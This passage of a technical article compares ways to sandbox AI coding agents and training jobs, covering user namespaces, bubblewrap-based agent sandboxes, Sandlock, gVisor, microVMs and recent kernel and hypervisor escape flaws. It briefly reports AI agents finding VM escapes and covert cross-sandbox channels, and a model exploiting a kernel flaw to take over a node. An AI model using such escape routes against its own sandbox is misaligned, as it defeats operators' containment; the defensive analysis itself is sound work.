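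Edera also lists over 40 kernel flaws from 2020 to 2025 that required a user namespace or became much easier to exploit with one. Eighteen were in nf_tables. An exploit for one of these, CVE-2024-1086, succeeded 99.4% of the time.

Edera has a commercial interest in the answer, but the mechanism it describes isn't in doubt. Its test is narrower than the title suggests. The container could already create a user namespace in the first half of the test, so an attacker could have used all 27 operations from the start. The test measures what a process gains by creating its own namespace, not the effect of an operator placing a container in a namespace, removing its capabilities and then blocking it from creating more namespaces.

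That combination keeps the protection Kubernetes describes and avoids most of the exposure Edera measured. It won't work for every job, because container builds, browsers and coding agents' own sandboxes often need to create namespaces. An operator who grants a container network rights because they are "only" namespaced also brings back part of the exposure.

### How distributions restrict them

Distributions have disagreed for years about whether ordinary users should be able to create user namespaces. In June 2022 a user asked Debian to turn them off by default and named six recent flaws that this would have blocked (*Bug#1012547*, 2022). Debian still leaves them on. As Debian developer smcv (2024) explained, the trade-off is that browsers and sandbox programs use these namespaces to isolate code without being root. If the feature is off, they have to start with root privileges, and a flaw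 in one of them can then give an attacker root.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 had user namespaces off for years, while Fedora enabled them early, according to trackr.live's *Ubuntu’s userns Mediation Is a Tripwire, Not a Wall*. Debian and Ubuntu can turn off user namespaces for ordinary users only. Other distributions instead offer a limit on the total number of namespaces, and setting it to zero also stops root from starting containers, as a discussion archived by Openwall (2024) notes.

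Ubuntu has tried to use AppArmor to restrict user namespaces without disabling them. Its 23.10 release introduced an optional rule that let only listed programs create user namespaces. In 24.04, the restriction is on by default. Any program may now create a user namespace, but an unlisted program cannot use capabilities inside it, so the kernel refuses the operations that make the namespace useful to an attacker. Browsers and other common programs are exempt.

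In March 2025 researchers announced three ways around the restriction, each giving an ordinary user a namespace with full capabilities. One of them used a standard Ubuntu tool to switch to the AppArmor profile of an exempt program. *The Journey of Bypassing Ubuntu’s Unprivileged Namespace Restriction* (Pumpkin, 2025) described another in June. A bypass doesn't give an attacker root, but it makes the old kernel flaws usable again. Ubuntu says the restriction reduces the attack surface but does not directly stop kernel exploits.

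Google found that 44% of the kernel exploits submitted to it needed a user namespace, which is the best available estimate of how much refusing user namespaces helps. *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) cites this figure as a reason for Ubuntu's restriction. If the same share applied to 12 usable flaws a year, refusing user namespaces would leave about 6.7. A host that stays open for seven days after each flaw would then be exposed 12% of the time instead of 21%. The real gain may be smaller, because researchers who can no longer use this route will look for others, and neither Copy Fail nor GhostLock needs a user namespace.

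### Sandboxes built into coding agents

On Linux, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use bubblewrap, a small program that builds a restricted view of the system without needing root privileges. On macOS, they use Apple's Seatbelt. These sandboxes mainly protect the developer's files and control network access.

Claude Code's sandbox sends a command's network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested host name against a list. The proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot inspect what a command sends to a permitted site. An optional seccomp filter blocks the local sockets that programs on the same machine use to communicate. Anthropic warns that allowing the wrong socket can undo the sandbox. For example, access to Docker's control socket effectively gives a command control of the host.

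Codex's network settings are stricter. By default, its commands have no network access and can write only to the project's workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In March 2026, OpenAI made bubblewrap the default sandboxing tool, replacing an earlier design based on Landlock. According to OpenAI's technical notes, the sandbox first makes the whole file system read-only and then allows writing in specific directories. It also applies a seccomp filter for network calls and a kernel setting called no-new-privileges, which stops any program started in the sandbox from gaining rights that its parent lacked.

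These limits work well against the accidents and thefts that agents most often cause. A mistaken clean-up script can't delete files outside the writable directories, and a malicious package can't easily send data to a server the network rules block. But code in a sandbox may still leak the developer's SSH keys if it can read them and reach a permitted website, so the operator has to restrict reading as well as writing.

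A kernel flaw in a permitted operation defeats the sandbox because the same kernel enforces all the sandbox's rules. If a test suite can exploit GhostLock, it can take over the kernel and then bypass the read-only file system, the network rules and the limits on the user's account.

No-new-privileges only partly protects against page-cache flaws. It would stop a sandboxed command from becoming root by running a system program whose cached copy it had altered. But if the command can reach the faulty code and read the program's file, it can still alter the cached copy. The developer or a background service may later run the same program outside the sandbox, where no-new-privileges doesn't apply.

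The restrictions on user namespaces also affect these agents. Ubuntu's developers planned no exemption for bubblewrap because it can start any program in a new namespace, so an exemption would let anyone bypass the restriction. A developer on Ubuntu may therefore have to choose between a working agent sandbox and a smaller attack surface for the rest of the machine.

The same conflict arises inside containers. Claude Code has a mode that works in Docker without the usual namespace rights, but Anthropic says this mode considerably weakens the sandbox. If a container doesn't support the Codex sandbox, OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* advises users to turn the sandbox off and configure the container to provide the protection. The container's settings are then the only barrier between the agent's commands and the host.

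An operator should also check that the sandbox starts. If a required package is missing or the platform isn't supported, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A setting turns this into an error, which is safer on an unattended machine because nobody is there to read the warning.

Anthropic uses stronger isolation than Bubblewrap for some products. According to Willison (2026), Claude.ai runs code in gVisor, a user-space kernel, and Cowork uses a full virtual machine. Anthropic uses Bubblewrap on the developer's own computer, where fewer strangers share the kernel and people notice delays.

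### Sandlock

Sandlock uses protections in the host's kernel that don't require root, a container image or a user namespace. Wang and Zheng designed it for agents that run many short commands on a developer's machine.

Sandlock gives the kernel every rule that it can set before a command runs, such as which directories the command may read. Landlock enforces the rules for files and network ports, and seccomp refuses dangerous system calls. A separate supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the command does while running, such as which server it contacts.

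If the supervisor checked a server's address in the command's memory and then told the kernel to continue, another thread could replace the address between the check and the connection. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this race by copying the address, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. The command receives the connection once it is open, too late to change its destination.

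Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the developer accepts or discards them. It can split a task into stages with different rights, so that the stage reading private data has no network access. The developer still has to choose the stages sensibly, because data can pass from one to the next.

Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
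|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Round trip for a small network message, when the supervisor checks each one | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The 5 ms that Sandlock adds per command would total 0.15 seconds a minute for an agent running 30 commands a minute. Starting a new Docker container for each command would take about 8 seconds a minute. Sandlock's advantage is smaller if the agent runs its whole session in one container, because the container then starts only once. The slower network messages hardly matter for calls to a language model, which take at least a tenth of a second.

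Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the sandbox's rules, including attempts to read a forbidden file, contact a server outside the list and exceed a memory limit. Sandlock enforced the rule each time. They tested only normal operation and did not try to break the kernel or the supervisor. Common tools such as Python, Node.js and make worked once they had access to their temporary directories.

Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and does not start on a kernel that lacks the Landlock features it needs. Its memory and process limits are weaker than those of control groups against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM instead for hostile code from several tenants.

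## gVisor and other user-space kernels

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel carries out every system call that the filters permit. A user-space kernel takes over most of this work. It runs on the host as an ordinary process, but the programs in its sandbox treat it as their kernel. The main example is gVisor, which Google released as open source in 2018 and offers on its Kubernetes service as GKE Sandbox. In October 2026 gVisor's developers announced that they were donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

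gVisor's central component, the Sentry, is a reimplementation of Linux in the programming language Go. It has its own code for files, memory, processes and networking. User-Mode Linux, an older system, also runs a kernel as a process, but that kernel is Linux itself, so it has Linux's flaws. The Sentry shares no code with Linux and is unlikely to contain the same mistakes.

### Reading a file

Suppose a test suite in a gVisor sandbox opens a source file stored on the host and reads it.

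1. The test suite makes an ordinary system call. gVisor's default interception method, Systrap, uses seccomp to stop the call and hand it to the Sentry. On suitable hosts an operator can instead choose a method based on KVM, Linux's support for virtualisation hardware.
2. The Sentry works out which file the test suite wants. If the file is on the host, the Sentry asks a separate process, the Gofer, to open it.
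3. The Gofer has slightly more rights than the Sentry. It opens the file and returns a file descriptor, which is a handle to the open file, as gVisor's *Resource Model* describes.
4. The Sentry uses this handle to make its own read call to the host kernel, then gives the data to the test suite.

Later reads of the same file can skip the Gofer. The directfs option lets the Sentry open files itself, which saves time but lets anyone who takes over the Sentry make more host system calls.

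Many system calls never reach the host. For example, when a program asks for its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. The processes in that table don't appear in the host's process list.

### Opening a network connection

If the test suite connects to a package registry, the Sentry creates the socket in its own network code. It tracks the TCP connection, assembles the packets and writes them to a virtual network device, according to an early description by gVisor's developers. The host kernel forwards the packets but never creates a socket for the test suite. Operators can turn on host networking to use the host's network code instead, but this weakens isolation.

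The Sentry still needs some host calls, for example to use open files, set timers, handle signals and synchronize threads. A seccomp filter blocks the rest. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry cannot start host programs or create host sockets with the usual settings. The filter only has to suit the Sentry, so it can be written without predicting which calls a coding agent will need. The agent can still start programs and open sockets, because the Sentry provides both.

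### Why Copy Fail did not reach the host

Copy Fail needs an AF_ALG socket. In gVisor, a program's request for one goes to the Sentry, which never passes an application's system call straight to the host. Programs can use only the features that gVisor's developers have reimplemented, and the developers leave out specialised ones. Even if they added AF_ALG, their own Go code would handle the request instead of the faulty Linux code. The Sentry also handles requests made through the older socketcall route, which caused trouble for Docker's filter.

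Google Cloud's *GKE* security bulletins state that Dirty Frag and Fragnesia don't affect GKE Sandbox either. Together with earlier bulletins, they make seven notices between 14 March and 14 May 2026, covering eight Linux flaws, and Google Cloud judged GKE Sandbox unaffected in all seven. Google Cloud is assessing its own product, but its judgements follow from the sandbox's design.

The bulletins also show that a default seccomp filter can protect against most of these flaws. Google's Autopilot clusters, which apply one, were not affected in their default configuration by the flaws in six of the seven notices. The exception was CVE-2025-38616, which affected Autopilot but not GKE Sandbox.

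To escape from gVisor to the host, an attacker would normally need one flaw that gives control of the Sentry and another in host kernel code that the Sentry's permitted calls can reach. For example, a sandboxed program can't directly use GhostLock, the flaw in Linux's futex locks, because the Sentry's code handles the program's futex calls. The Sentry makes its own futex calls to the host, but an attacker who controlled it could exploit GhostLock only if the Sentry's filter allowed the particular futex operations involved.

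The earlier exposure model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a usable host flaw is open 21% of the time, a usable Sentry flaw is open 5% of the time, and the two are independent. Both are then open at once about 1% of the time (0.21 × 0.05). The 5% is only an assumption. The benefit is smaller against an attacker who has an unpublished Sentry flaw, because that attacker can wait for the next usable host flaw.

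### What gVisor costs

gVisor doesn't slow down ordinary computation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. The extra cost comes mainly from system calls:

Added time = number of calls × added time per call

If gVisor added two microseconds to each system call, a program that normally makes 10,000 calls per second would take 2% longer to run, and a busy database that makes 200,000 would take 40% longer. The two-microsecond figure is illustrative, since the delay varies with the call, the processor and the interception method.

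gVisor's *Performance Guide* can mislead because it mostly reports tests with ptrace, a slow interception method, on an old version of Debian. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced the much faster method that is now the default. Even before that, engineers at the Chinese financial-technology company Ant reported on the gVisor blog (2021) that 70% of their applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. But Ant had tuned gVisor for its own applications, so other users could not assume the same result.

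*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a TCP connection in a deployment of AI agents in healthcare. The delay hardly mattered because the agents then waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model's reply. It would matter more to a program that opens hundreds of short connections one after another.

File performance is harder to summarise. gVisor's guide suggests that large reads and writes take little extra time, while programs that do many small file operations slow down more. But in August 2026 a user measured gVisor as five to six times faster than ordinary containers in a disk benchmark (Junior, 2026, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*). A sandbox can't make a disk faster, so the benchmark was probably reading or writing memory in one case and the disk in the other. Operators would learn more by timing their own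 builds.

The memory each Sentry needs is mostly fixed, but it grows as programs open files and sockets. gVisor can return unused memory to the host while it runs, which helps operators fit many sandboxes on one machine.

Sources disagree about the speed of memory access. The guide reports no added overhead once a program's memory is in place. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents Edera's competing product, found memory copying noticeably slower in gVisor. The difference may come partly from setting up the memory. According to *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), gVisor has to map the program's memory to the Sentry's and then the Sentry's to the host's. That study also found that performance fell as neighbouring jobs put more load on the host's shared memory allocator.

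gVisor usually starts quickly because it doesn't boot a guest operating system. *Goldilocks Isolation* measured 0.68 seconds, against 0.57 for an ordinary Docker container. *Nanvix* (2026) measured a median of 161 milliseconds with a different setup, but the slowest 1% of starts took about 1.2 seconds or more. If a training system needs a thousand sandboxes before it can continue, those slow starts may determine how long it waits.

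### Millions of sandboxes a day at Tencent

Compatibility may be a bigger obstacle than speed. A coding agent can run almost any project, and each project may depend on some detail of Linux that the Sentry handles differently. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) explain why Tencent chose gVisor and how they tested it.

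Tencent wanted to keep agents away from the host kernel without giving up its existing Docker and Kubernetes systems. gVisor allowed this, and it also runs inside ordinary rented VMs. Tan and colleagues write that microVMs need physical machines, although some VMs can run other VMs inside them. They also cite gVisor's faster start-up, lower resource use and support for GPUs.

One study ran 74,379 coding tasks from ten datasets in both ordinary containers and gVisor. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor, compared with 86.78% in ordinary containers. After repairs, the gVisor pass rate rose to 86.91%. About 13% of the tasks also failed in ordinary containers, so most of the failures had nothing to do with gVisor.

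Two datasets account for about nine-tenths of the improvement, because one repair often fixed hundreds of similar tasks. Tan and colleagues used AI agents to compare logs and source code and to propose causes, which engineers then reviewed. The problems included the following:

| Cause | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor changed a field that Linux leaves alone when a program waits for input | The terminal program tmux used 96.6% of a processor core while idle | Correct gVisor; use fell to 0% |
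| gVisor lacked a call for copying part of a file, and sent no notice when a program emptied one | Tests of the file-sharing program syncthing failed | Add both to gVisor |
| Files that describe the system were missing | Some programs failed or behaved unusually | Add the files |
| Terminals handled signals and some commands differently from Linux | Interactive programs misbehaved | Correct gVisor |
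| The build tool Gradle deleted a directory while another task was writing to it | Builds often failed in gVisor, and in 5 of 7 runs in an ordinary container | Run the cleaning and testing steps separately |

The bug was in Gradle, but gVisor's slower system calls made it appear more often. Tencent also advises running fewer CMake tasks in parallel and downloading Maven packages in advance. Scala needs a larger call stack and a longer time limit for the first build. Tencent's engineers have contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor, which also benefit other users.

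gVisor and ordinary containers passed nearly the same number of tasks in total, but not all the same tasks. Based on Tencent's percentages, gVisor passed about 186 more tasks than ordinary containers on four datasets and about 90 fewer on three others. Unreliable tests probably explain some of this difference. For example, one test of the website generator Jekyll failed about a third of the time in any environment, depending on test order. All 89 tasks in terminal-bench2 passed in ordinary containers, but two still failed in gVisor after the repairs.

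gVisor's compatibility has continued to grow since Tencent's tests. In September 2026 its developers added support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

### Amazon's different choice

Not every large agent-training system uses a user-space kernel. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. The service runs the model's code as root in ordinary containers, without a seccomp filter or a user namespace, and these containers share each node's kernel with other jobs.

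Sandman did not use gVisor, partly because gVisor only partially supports the packet filter that Sandman's firewall rules rely on. These rules run inside each pod and block outgoing traffic. Amazon could enforce similar rules outside the pod, but Sandman's account can't create Kubernetes network policies. Yan and colleagues had not measured gVisor's overhead.

Sandman's stated protections don't include defense against a malicious co-tenant. A model that found and exploited a kernel flaw during training could therefore take over the node and interfere with other jobs.

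### Saving and restoring a sandbox

A new sandbox may start in a fraction of a second, but the agent still has to load its programming language, libraries and project. The cloud company Modal (2025), which uses gVisor, found that importing the machine-learning library PyTorch alone makes 26,000 system calls. An operator can avoid repeating this work by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of a running sandbox.

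A gVisor checkpoint contains the sandbox's processes, open files, network sockets and memory. Restoring it lets the programs continue from the same point, on the same machine or another one. gVisor could do this in 2018, but slowly. On 12 November 2026 its developers published new times for restoring a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory:

| Where the checkpoint is | Before | Now | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
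| On a slow disk | 5,106 ms | 939 ms | 5.4 times |
| In the host's page cache | 651 ms | 71 ms | 9.2 times |

The disk is now the limit in the first case. The second case depends on the checkpoint already being in memory. This is likely when an operator starts many copies of the same sandbox in a short time, because the first copy reads the checkpoint from disk and later ones can use the cached data.

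In April, gVisor stopped compressing checkpoints by default. *Changing runsc checkpoint compression default* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that compression saved little space in some of the developers' tests. Without compression, gVisor can restore the Sentry's state and the programs' memory at the same time.

Operators should treat a checkpoint as a secret. If a program had an access token in memory, the checkpoint contains it, and every restored copy will too. It is safer to make the checkpoint before giving the sandbox any credentials or running untrusted code in it.

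### What remains exposed

The Sentry is a large program with its own flaws. Go prevents most memory-corruption errors, and gVisor's developers keep code that bypasses Go's memory protections in separate files for easier review. They also continuously test the Sentry with unusual inputs. Go doesn't prevent logic flaws such as Copy Fail. The bugs that Tencent found were compatibility errors, and none is known to allow an escape, but they show how easily a reimplementation can differ from what its developers intended.

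Sandboxes can also share cached files. Abudraham and colleagues could still detect other workloads' file activity under gVisor by timing reads, on both the Systrap and KVM platforms. The signal became much weaker or disappeared when they used storage that bypassed the host's page cache.

On hosts that mix gVisor with ordinary containers, an attacker in an ordinary container could use Copy Fail to alter a cached file, and a gVisor sandbox that reads the same host file could receive the altered version. gVisor stops its own programs from reaching the faulty code but doesn't protect the files it reads from changes made elsewhere on the host. These hosts therefore still need prompt kernel updates.

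An attacker may also avoid the sandbox. In June 2026 Google Cloud warned of flaws in containerd, the software that prepares containers on a node. Someone with permission to create pods could use a malicious image to run commands on the host. GKE Sandbox gave no protection because containerd processed the image's settings before starting gVisor. This matters for CI because build systems often have permission to create pods.

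### Access to GPUs

GPU programs need a driver that runs in the host's kernel. gVisor's nvproxy component copies a program's requests and passes them to NVIDIA's driver on the host. It doesn't reimplement the driver, so GPU-heavy programs lose little speed, but a program can still reach any flaw in the driver code that handles permitted requests.

nvproxy reduces this exposure by allowing only certain requests and device files. By default it permits computing and basic management functions but not graphics or video. gVisor's *GPU Support* guide warns that enabling more of these functions exposes more of the driver. Even for permitted functions, nvproxy doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU reads and writes directly. At one stage gVisor also forwarded two groups of old or undocumented NVIDIA commands without checking their contents, and a developer wrote a change to reject them.

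Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation says that the service doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver flaws. It also advises against letting several pods take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. The GPUBreach attack showed that an attacker can reach root through the graphics driver.

Operators have to update the GPU driver promptly, but gVisor supports only specific driver versions. Before installing a security update, they need to check that their version of gVisor supports it, or GPU jobs may stop working. Most software builds and tests don't need a GPU, so operators can limit the risk by giving GPU access only to jobs that do.

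### Is gVisor weaker than a virtual machine?

*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) argues that gVisor isolates programs less well than Kata Containers because the host kernel still handles some of gVisor's system calls. Kata Containers runs containers in small VMs.

gVisor's developers reply that VMs also depend on host code. When a guest reads its virtual disk, the hypervisor may make a read call on the host, much as the Sentry does. The hypervisor also has to emulate devices, and that code can be more complicated than a simple system call. Some of it runs in the host's kernel, while the part that runs as an ordinary process often has no sandbox of its own. In the developers' view, using virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system safer.

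Making host calls doesn't in itself make gVisor weaker than a microVM, but *Locked In, Leaked Out* found that gVisor frequently used the host's memory allocator under load, whereas a microVM made no further calls for memory after setting up its own. Frequent use doesn't prove that the allocator is exploitable, but it means that ordinary activity in a gVisor sandbox exercises more of the host kernel's memory management.

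gVisor's developers themselves call VMs the "gold standard of workload isolation" in their introduction, while criticising their cost. For hostile tenants, a microVM with very few devices is probably the stronger choice. A conventional VM with many emulated devices and an unprotected hypervisor process has a less obvious advantage over gVisor.

Operators can also run gVisor inside a VM. A program that escapes from gVisor then controls only the VM's kernel and needs another flaw to reach the physical host. This helps most when each tenant has a separate VM, because gVisor is the only barrier between tenants who share one.

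## Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel becomes root only inside the VM. The processor and the hypervisor then have to isolate the attacker from the host.

### How the processor separates guests

Modern processors have a separate mode in which a guest's kernel runs directly on the processor and handles its own programs' system calls, so most work runs at nearly full speed. When the guest tries to affect the rest of the machine, such as by using a device, the processor pauses it and hands control to the hypervisor. On Linux hosts, the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, together with an ordinary process that emulates the guest's devices.

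The processor also translates memory addresses twice. It first uses page tables kept by the guest's kernel to convert a program's addresses into locations in the guest's memory. It then converts those into locations in the host's physical memory, using a second set of tables that only the hypervisor can change. Root in the guest can rewrite the first set, but the second still leads only to memory that the hypervisor has assigned to that guest. Devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, so a separate unit, the IOMMU, sets similar limits for them. Edera relies on both mechanisms to separate the VMs in its container product.

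Each VM keeps its page cache in its own memory, so if an attacker uses Copy Fail in one VM, the altered page affects only programs in that VM. Even if two VMs start from the same disk image, each makes its own copy of the files it reads. Xint Code's attack on a neighbouring payments service would therefore fail if each service had its own VM.

### Full virtual machines, Firecracker and Kata Containers

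A full VM imitates an ordinary computer closely enough to run almost any operating system. QEMU, a common choice on Linux, can emulate more than 40 devices, including sound cards and USB controllers. Every device adds to the attack surface, because the process that emulates it has to handle whatever data the guest sends.

Firecracker, which Amazon developed for Lambda and Fargate, originally emulated little more than a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Amazon's 2020 paper *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues) reports that the program has about 50,000 lines of Rust, 96% fewer than QEMU. Rust prevents most memory-corruption errors. A companion program, the jailer, confines the Firecracker process with the host's own security features, as a second line of defence if a guest takes it over.

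Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in a small VM and lets the operator choose the hypervisor, such as QEMU or Firecracker.

| | Full VM with QEMU | Firecracker | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated devices | More than 40 available | Four kinds at first; later versions add some | Those of the chosen hypervisor |
| Start-up time | Usually several seconds or more for a complete operating system | Under 125 ms until the application starts | That of the chosen hypervisor, plus the time to start the container |
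| Extra memory | About 131 MB for the host process | About 3 MB for the host process | About 120 MiB with Firecracker, including the guest's operating system |

The QEMU and Firecracker figures are from the 2020 paper, and the Kata figure is an example in the Kubernetes documentation. An operator should measure current versions before buying hardware.

### Fitting several hundred jobs on one host

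Suppose a host has 480 GiB of memory left for jobs, and each job needs 1 GiB. The number that fit is:

Jobs = available memory ÷ (memory per job + extra memory per job)

For Firecracker this is 491,520 ÷ (1,024 + 3), or 478 jobs, compared with 480 in ordinary containers.

This leaves out the page cache, which containers can share but VMs can't. If every job reads 200 MiB of common libraries and tools, the difference is much larger:

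| Setup | Extra memory per job | Jobs that fit | Jobs that fit with 200 MiB of common files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary containers | Close to 0 | 480 | 479 |
| Firecracker | 3 MiB | 478 | 400 |
| Kata with Firecracker | 120 MiB | 429 | 365 |
| QEMU | 131 MiB | 425 | 362 |

The rows for Firecracker and QEMU slightly understate memory use because they exclude the guest's kernel, which Kata's figure includes. Even so, the duplicated files use far more memory than the Firecracker process. The host could recover some of this memory by merging identical pages from different guests, but a guest could then learn what its neighbours have in memory by timing its own writes. Firecracker's developers advise operators to turn merging off.

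A host may run out of processor cores before it runs out of memory. The Kubernetes example also reserves a quarter of a core for each Kata pod, so 429 pods would reserve about 107 cores before running any job. Operators can set a lower reservation if their own measurements support it.

Start-up time is less of a constraint. Agache and colleagues reported that one host could create up to 150 Firecracker VMs per second. At that rate, 400 would take under three seconds, which is negligible compared with a ten-minute test suite.

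### SideKernel

SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for running Claude Code on a Mac. Prasakis built it on Apple's Virtualization framework, with a small Linux kernel from the Kata project and an Ubuntu file system. It creates a new VM each time it starts, though developers can save installed packages and settings for the next one.

VirtioFS shares the developer's current folder on the host with the VM. The agent can read, change or delete anything in that folder, just as it could without a sandbox. Claude's credentials stay on the Mac, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. The developer can also block all network traffic except requests to Anthropic's API.

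Prasakis accepted some risks to make SideKernel easier to use. If a program in the VM opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes the port available on the Mac. This is convenient for testing a website, but a hostile agent could use it to offer a malicious service.

SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product. Three other microVM tools each passed 12. The tests checked whether a tool had particular features for sharing files, using the network and setting up the environment. They didn't measure speed, memory use or resistance to attack, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Prasakis both developed and tested SideKernel.

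The tests came from problems that people described in Prasakis's survey. Of the 42 agent users who had no sandbox, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one, including 21 who had never considered it and 11 who knew of no good option. Only four of the 33 current and former users complained that isolation was slow, while eight had trouble with networking and eight with having to set everything up again. The groups are small, but their answers suggest that faster VMs alone would not persuade many more developers to use a sandbox. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real share of sandbox users to be lower than in the survey.

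### Flaws that let a guest reach the host

The hypervisor's own code can contain flaws, and researchers published several serious ones in 2026:

| Date | Software | Type of flaw | What a guest could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | Memory corruption in page-table code | Crash the host or corrupt its kernel's memory |
| 7 April | Firecracker (CVE-2026-5747) | Write outside a buffer in device emulation | Crash the Firecracker process, or possibly run code on the host |
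| 16 May | VMware ESXi | Memory corruption | Escape and run code across tenants |
| June | KVM on ARM64 processors (ITScape, CVE-2026-46316) | Guest-to-host escape | Reach the host |
| July | KVM on Intel and AMD processors (Januscape, CVE-2026-53359) | Use-after-free in page-table code | Become root on the host |
| August | KVM on Intel and AMD processors (Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561) | Error in page-table code | Become root on the host |

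An Amazon engineer reported the March flaw, and the notice on the oss-security mailing list says only that it might help an attacker escape. Exploiting the Firecracker flaw required root in the guest, and running code on the host also required extra conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) lists the affected versions as 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, and AWS says none of its services were affected. A January flaw in the jailer could let someone overwrite files on the host, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026).

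Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, also disclosed ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape. Security Affairs' *Januscape* calls ITScape the first publicly demonstrated KVM escape on ARM64. Januscape had been in the kernel since August 2010, and developers fixed it on 16 June 2026. According to Red Hat (2026), the error behind Zapscape dates from 2008 but became dangerous only after a change in Linux 5.9 in 2020.

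Januscape and Zapscape are flaws in shadow paging, an older method in which KVM builds the combined page tables in software. On modern processors, KVM needs this mainly for nested virtualisation, where a guest runs its own VMs. The Hacker News (2026) describes Zapscape as a risk for hosts that offer nested virtualisation to untrusted guests, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* recommends turning it off as a mitigation for Januscape. Most test suites don't need nested virtualisation, although an Android emulator might. An operator who runs microVMs inside rented VMs does need it, and this exposes the cloud provider's host to such flaws.

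An attacker needs root or kernel privileges in the guest to use either flaw, so updating the guest's kernel and running jobs there as an ordinary user still help protect the host. Under the earlier exposure model, the host would be at risk about 6% of the time if usable KVM flaws appeared three times a year and each stayed open for seven days. If the attacker also needed a guest kernel flaw, and one was available 21% of the time independently of the KVM flaws, the figure would be about 1%. It stays at 6% if the job has passwordless sudo in the guest, as on GitHub's standard runners.

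VM escapes earn much higher rewards than LPE. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, the prize for escaping VMware ESXi was $150,000, with a further $50,000 available. Nguyễn Hoàng Thạch of the security company STAR Labs won the full $200,000, as Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports. Another contestant could not get an ESXi exploit working in time, according to the organiser's results page, Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). The page also lists $7,500 for privilege escalation on Windows 11, but that was the fifth win against the same target, and later wins earn less.

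Anintent reports that nobody claimed a $250,000 prize for escaping Microsoft's Hyper-V and treats this as a sign of Hyper-V's strength. The unclaimed prize is weak evidence, because contestants may have preferred targets on which they had already made progress. Prizes are also a poor measure of what it costs to find an escape with AI. OpenAI's agents came across their QEMU flaw while searching for local privilege escalation.

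### Shared processors and graphics cards

OpenAI's agents found virtual machine escapes and hardware side channels while testing the company's own isolation, according to *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (The Hacker News, 2026).

A side channel reveals information through an effect such as timing. Guests on the same processor may share caches, small stores of recently used data, so one guest's activity can change how quickly another gets its own data. The hypervisor's memory tables don't prevent this, because neither guest reads memory that belongs to the other. Side channels may leak encryption keys or let two jobs communicate when the operator has cut off their network, but they don't give anyone root access.

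Operators can reduce the risk by never running two tenants on the same core at once. Many processors run two threads on each core, so this means turning that feature off or giving both threads to one tenant. Cores also share some caches, so only a separate machine removes all sharing. The expense of a separate machine is easier to justify for a job that handles a company's release keys than for ordinary tests.

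An operator can assign a whole graphics card to one guest, which then runs the driver in its own kernel. An attack on the driver, as in GPUBreach, would give the attacker root in the guest, not on the host, provided the IOMMU confines the card to the guest's memory. The card may still hold data or altered firmware when the job ends, so the operator has to reset it before assigning it to someone else. Dividing one card between several guests costs less but adds software and hardware that must keep the tenants apart.

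### Shared folders and networks

To be useful to a developer, a coding agent in a VM needs the project's files, usually some network access and a way to use credentials. The host software that provides these can have flaws even when the hypervisor has none.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 flaws published in 2026 in Docker's microVM sandbox for agents. None of them breaks the processor's separation of memory. Six concern files, folders or local sockets, three concern the network and two could expose credentials or data. The last could let another user of the host become root if someone had started the sandbox program as root with unsafe settings.

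The most serious vulnerability, CVE-2026-77179, was in the software that shares folders on Macs. The software could follow a link created by the guest out of the shared folder, which let the guest read or change other files on the Mac. CVE-2026-79994, published on the same day in September, allowed a similar escape to local sockets. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), published in August by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a folder that stayed writable after the operator had shared it as read-only.

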